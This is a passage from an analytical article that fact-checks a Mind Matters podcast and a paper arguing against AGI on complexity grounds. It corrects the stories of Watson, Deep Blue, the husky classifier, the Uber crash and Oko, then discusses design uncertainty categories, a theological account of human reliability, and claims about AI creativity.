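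The center also helped fund Haug's AGI paper, according to the acknowledgment on the paper's first page, though Haug and colleagues don't give the amount or name who received it. Marks directed the center, co-wrote the paper, and interviewed its first author on the center's podcast. The podcast therefore wasn't an independent assessment of the paper's arithmetic, though these ties don't make the arithmetic wrong.

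### Five stories about AI going wrong

Marks borrowed the format of episode 160 from Paul Harvey, a radio broadcaster who told familiar stories with a little-known twist at the end. Marks began each of the five stories. Haug supplied the twist for the first four, and Marks finished the fifth himself. All five come from the opening pages of the AGI paper.

The first is about Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. One clue asked for the decade in which the first modern crossword and Oreo cookies appeared. The correct answer was the 1910s. Ken Jennings guessed the 1920s, the host ruled him wrong, and Watson then gave the same answer. Haug said the programmers hadn't foreseen this. Watson received the clues as text and couldn't hear the other players, so it couldn't rule out Jennings's answer.

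Haug's second twist concerns the 1997 match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Marks said that one strange move unsettled Kasparov, and he lost. Haug then explained that Deep Blue had picked the move at random because it couldn't find a good one, as Murray Campbell, one of its designers, admitted more than a decade later.

This version merges moves from two games. Campbell told Foo (2014), for the radio story *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that the random move came near the end of game one. Deep Blue was already losing, and the move was so bad that his team resigned right away. Kasparov's aide, Mig Greengard, said the move that shook Kasparov was a very strong one in game two. Kasparov had set a trap that he expected any computer to fall for, but Deep Blue avoided it. He later resigned in a position he could have drawn.

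Haug, Marks and Dembski added to the confusion in the paper. They quoted a grandmaster who had praised Deep Blue for "defending while ahead", and compared his praise to mistaking a child's finger painting for great art. But Deep Blue wasn't ahead in game one, when it made the random move, so the grandmaster can't have been describing that move. His praise fits game two much better. So does Kasparov's remark, quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014), that the machine had turned down a "decisive short-term advantage".

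The mistake was common. The paper's source, a *Wired* article by Finley (2012), did not make clear which game the move came from, and TIME also blamed the bug for the move that upset Kasparov in game two. Mind Matters' own write-up of the episode, *When AI Fails, the Results Are Sometimes Amusing. Sometimes Not* (2021), gives the correct order. An editor's note there quotes an article from The Conversation, which says that Kasparov won the game in which the random move occurred and that IBM fixed the bug before the next game.

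The bug may still have affected the match. Campbell theorized that it led Kasparov to overestimate the machine and miss the draw in game two, though he admitted to Foo that he didn't know if this was true. Greengard said that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous.

The third story is about a neural network that mistook a husky for a wolf. Haug said that all the wolves in its training pictures had snow behind them and none of the dogs did, so it had learned to detect snow. In the paper, he and his co-authors cited a TEDx talk and wrote that the programmers discovered this after the mistake.

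In fact, the researchers created the flaw on purpose. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and two colleagues built the classifier for *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced a way of explaining a model's predictions. They chose 20 training images by hand so that only the wolves had snow behind them, and they wrote that they had "trained this bad classifier intentionally". On 60 more images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

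The researchers wanted to know if people would notice. They showed test subjects ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong. More than a third of the subjects trusted it, and slightly fewer than half mentioned snow as something it might be using. Trust fell substantially once the subjects saw explanations of the predictions.

The wolf detector is therefore a bad example of an unforeseen failure, but it is good evidence that a model can give right answers for the wrong reason, and that people who check a few of them may not notice. Bui described a real unforeseen failure, in which a small network he had trained to tell cats from dogs with 97% or 98% accuracy classified a kumquat as a dog. A simple classifier with only two labels has to pick one of them, whatever the picture shows.

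In the fourth story, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Haug said the car didn't recognize her as a pedestrian and so did nothing to avoid her, which is broadly right. He also said an engineer who had worked on the car thought it could see her. The paper identifies this engineer as Steven Shladover, who was a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, not one of the car's developers.

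The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that Uber's software made no allowance for jaywalkers. It also faulted the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. Haug, Marks and Dembski also blame a conflict between the car's radar, lidar and camera, but the NTSB wording they quote seems only to describe how the car combined the three to track objects. The software's failure to allow for jaywalkers is the better explanation, and people cross roads away from crosswalks too often for this to count as an exotic combination of circumstances.

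Marks himself told the most alarming story, about a false alarm on 26 September 1983. The Soviet satellite warning system Oko gave a warning of incoming American missiles after its satellites picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, correctly suspected that the alarm was false. Marks said that Oko told the Soviet leadership to launch a counterstrike, but the system only gave warnings, and people decided whether to retaliate.

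The corrections don't affect the paper's counting argument, which doesn't depend on any of these stories. They do weaken the stories as evidence that complexity caused the failures. One flaw was deliberate, and IBM fixed another within a day. The seriousness of a failure also depends less on a system's complexity than on what it controls, and a simple sensor can do more damage than Watson if someone connects it to a missile. Nor can a list of failures show how often complex systems fail. Haug and his co-authors contrast these failures with one narrow system, Israel's Harpy anti-radar missile, which they say worked without flaw.

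### What designers know and don't know

In episode 161, after going through the paper's washing machine and image examples, Haug sorted failures by what the designers knew. He started from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defense secretary, about known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. He and his co-authors had added a fourth category, and each has a place in the paper's design performance matrix:

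- Known knowns are situations the designer has tested, so the matrix already has a result for them.
- Known unknowns are situations the designer knows about but hasn't tested. They have a row in the matrix, but the result is blank.
- Unknown knowns are situations that should have been obvious but that the designer overlooked. They have no row at all. The paper's name for them is "overlooked knowns".
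- Unknown unknowns also have no row, but here even an expert wouldn't have thought of including one.

A missing row usually means the designer left out a whole variable. Haug called the unknown unknowns "the most troubling" because expertise doesn't protect against them.

The paper and the podcast mostly agree on where the failures belong, with one clear exception:

| Failure | In the paper | On the podcast |
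|---|---|---|
| Watson's repeated answer | Overlooked known | Unknown known (Haug), the same category |
| Deep Blue's random move | Known unknown | Not classified |
| Husky taken for a wolf | Known unknown | Not classified |
| Plastic bags taken for rocks or deer | Overlooked known | Unknown unknown (Haug) |
| Uber death | Overlooked known | Not classified |
| Oko false alarm | "Unanticipated unknown" | Probably an unknown unknown (Marks) |

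Haug told listeners that an expert designer couldn't have foreseen the trouble with plastic bags, but he and his co-authors had written in the paper that the experts who failed to anticipate it "should have." The paper's claim is more convincing, since anyone who drives regularly has seen bags and other debris blow across a road.

The two categories need different remedies. Someone who knows driving well can catch an overlooked known before the car is on the road, but only experience on real roads is likely to reveal an unknown unknown. By the paper's classification, Oko is the only one of the six failures that expertise might not have caught. The other five involve things that designers overlooked or hadn't tested, which suggests that ordinary oversights are a bigger problem than unforeseeable failures.

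Finally, Haug said that an expert can often predict a test's result without running it. This saves time, but it fills a blank in the matrix with an educated guess, which is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Bui added that checking a system can take more expertise than building it. He had ordered a Ford Bronco, and Ford had to replace the model's hardtop roofs after its quality control failed to catch faulty ones.

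### Why human beings work so well

After Haug went through the four categories, Marks objected to the paper's argument by asking why people work reliably even though they are extremely complex.

Haug answered from his religious beliefs. In Mind Matters' *The Pareto Tradeoff* (2021), the write-up of this part of the episode, he attributed human reliability to a creator "with an extremely large depth of domain expertise". He added that this creator also made the domain and could foresee everything people would ever encounter. Marks was delighted with the phrase but pressed him on it, pointing out that people die of COVID and hemlock, some are born with defects, and others get cancer.

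Haug had two explanations. The first was that every design involves trade-offs. A body could perhaps resist hemlock with an extra metabolic pathway, but a human body may not have room for a defense against every poison. He said he didn't claim to know all the design implications of making a human being. His second explanation was the Fall, the biblical account of how human sin corrupted a perfect creation. Haug said he believes in "the God of the Bible" and thinks disease comes from this corruption.

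These remarks, his clearest public statement about human origins, show that he believes God designed human beings. He presented this as a personal belief, not a result of his research, and didn't mention evolution, the age of the Earth or Dembski's arguments.

In his reply to Marks, Haug concedes that a very complex system can be reliable if its designer knows enough, which fits the paper's emphasis on expertise. But his argument will only persuade people who already believe in such a creator. It also can't be tested, because he can explain good health as good design and illness as either a trade-off or a result of the Fall. The two men didn't quite agree, either. Marks said he shared Haug's view that trade-offs didn't apply before the Fall, but Haug had just described them as something the creator chose when designing people.

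Biologists would explain human reliability by evolution. Nobody has to foresee the contingencies, because the environment tests every generation and individuals that cope badly tend to leave fewer descendants. This resembles the cycle of building, testing and redesigning that Haug and his co-authors recommend, repeated over an immense number of generations with many failures.

Natural selection has also produced bodies that can deal with new threats. The immune system makes a vast range of antibodies, largely at random, and multiplies the ones that fit an invader. This helped most people recover from COVID, even though the virus was new to humans. Evolution also explains many of the body's failures. Selection has little effect on illnesses that strike after people have raised their children, which is one reason bodies become less reliable with age.

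Marks and Dembski object that evolution must have received its information from somewhere. In articles from 2009 and 2010, which the AGI paper cites, they call this principle "conservation of information" and argue that finding a search that beats blind chance is, on average, at least as hard as finding the target blindly. If the environment supplies the information, as their critics say, the objection is only about where the environment's order came from, and it doesn't rule out selection using that order to produce reliable bodies.

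### Marks on what AI will never do

At the end of the episode, Marks, the host, made claims that go well beyond the paper. According to the full transcript of Mind Matters' *AI*, he said that AI "will never be creative, never understand, and will never be sentient", and called this a major position of the center. He treated these as obstacles to AGI separate from complexity, which he said expert engineering could possibly overcome, so he didn't think the contingency explosion made AGI impossible.

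Haug argued only from complexity and testing. He neither endorsed nor disputed Marks's claims, so we can't tell whether he agreed with them. It's easy to credit him with more because, near the start of the compilation, Marks declares the search for AGI as useless as the alchemists' attempts to create a homunculus, a tiny artificial person. Marks says this in the interview with Bui, in which Haug took no part. In the conversation with Haug, Bui predicted that AI would become more specialized, but general-purpose models have since developed in the opposite direction.

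Marks believes that creativity, understanding and sentience are not algorithmic, so no computer program can have them. His test for creativity is the Lovelace test, which a program passes only if its designers can't explain how it produced its output. He supports his claim about understanding with the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for replying to Chinese messages. The replies convince native speakers, but the person understands none of them.

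The claim about creativity looks much weaker now than it did in 2021. In December 2023, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues reported in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, had improved on the best known answer to one case of the cap set problem. The problem is to find the largest set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension such that no three lie in a line, where lines can wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points. FunSearch used a language model to write and revise short programs and a separate program to score the results, and one of the model's programs built a set of 512. Most people would readily call this creative if a person had done it, and AI systems have solved much harder problems since.

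Marks could reply that the creativity belongs to the people who built the system, as he said about AI in general on the podcast. They wrote the scoring program and the outline that the model filled in. But they didn't know of the larger set, and developers can't trace in detail how a language model comes up with a program, so the result arguably passes the Lovelace test. If Marks would credit the programmers for anything a program discovered, no discovery could count as evidence against his view.

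The discovery doesn't settle whether AI can understand or feel anything. Searle devised the Chinese room to show that correct answers don't guarantee understanding, and the larger set is a correct answer. Someone who defines understanding as the ability to apply ideas to new problems may see the discovery as evidence of understanding, but someone who defines it as conscious comprehension won't. Sentience is the capacity to have feelings, and there is no known reason choosing points on a grid should require feelings.
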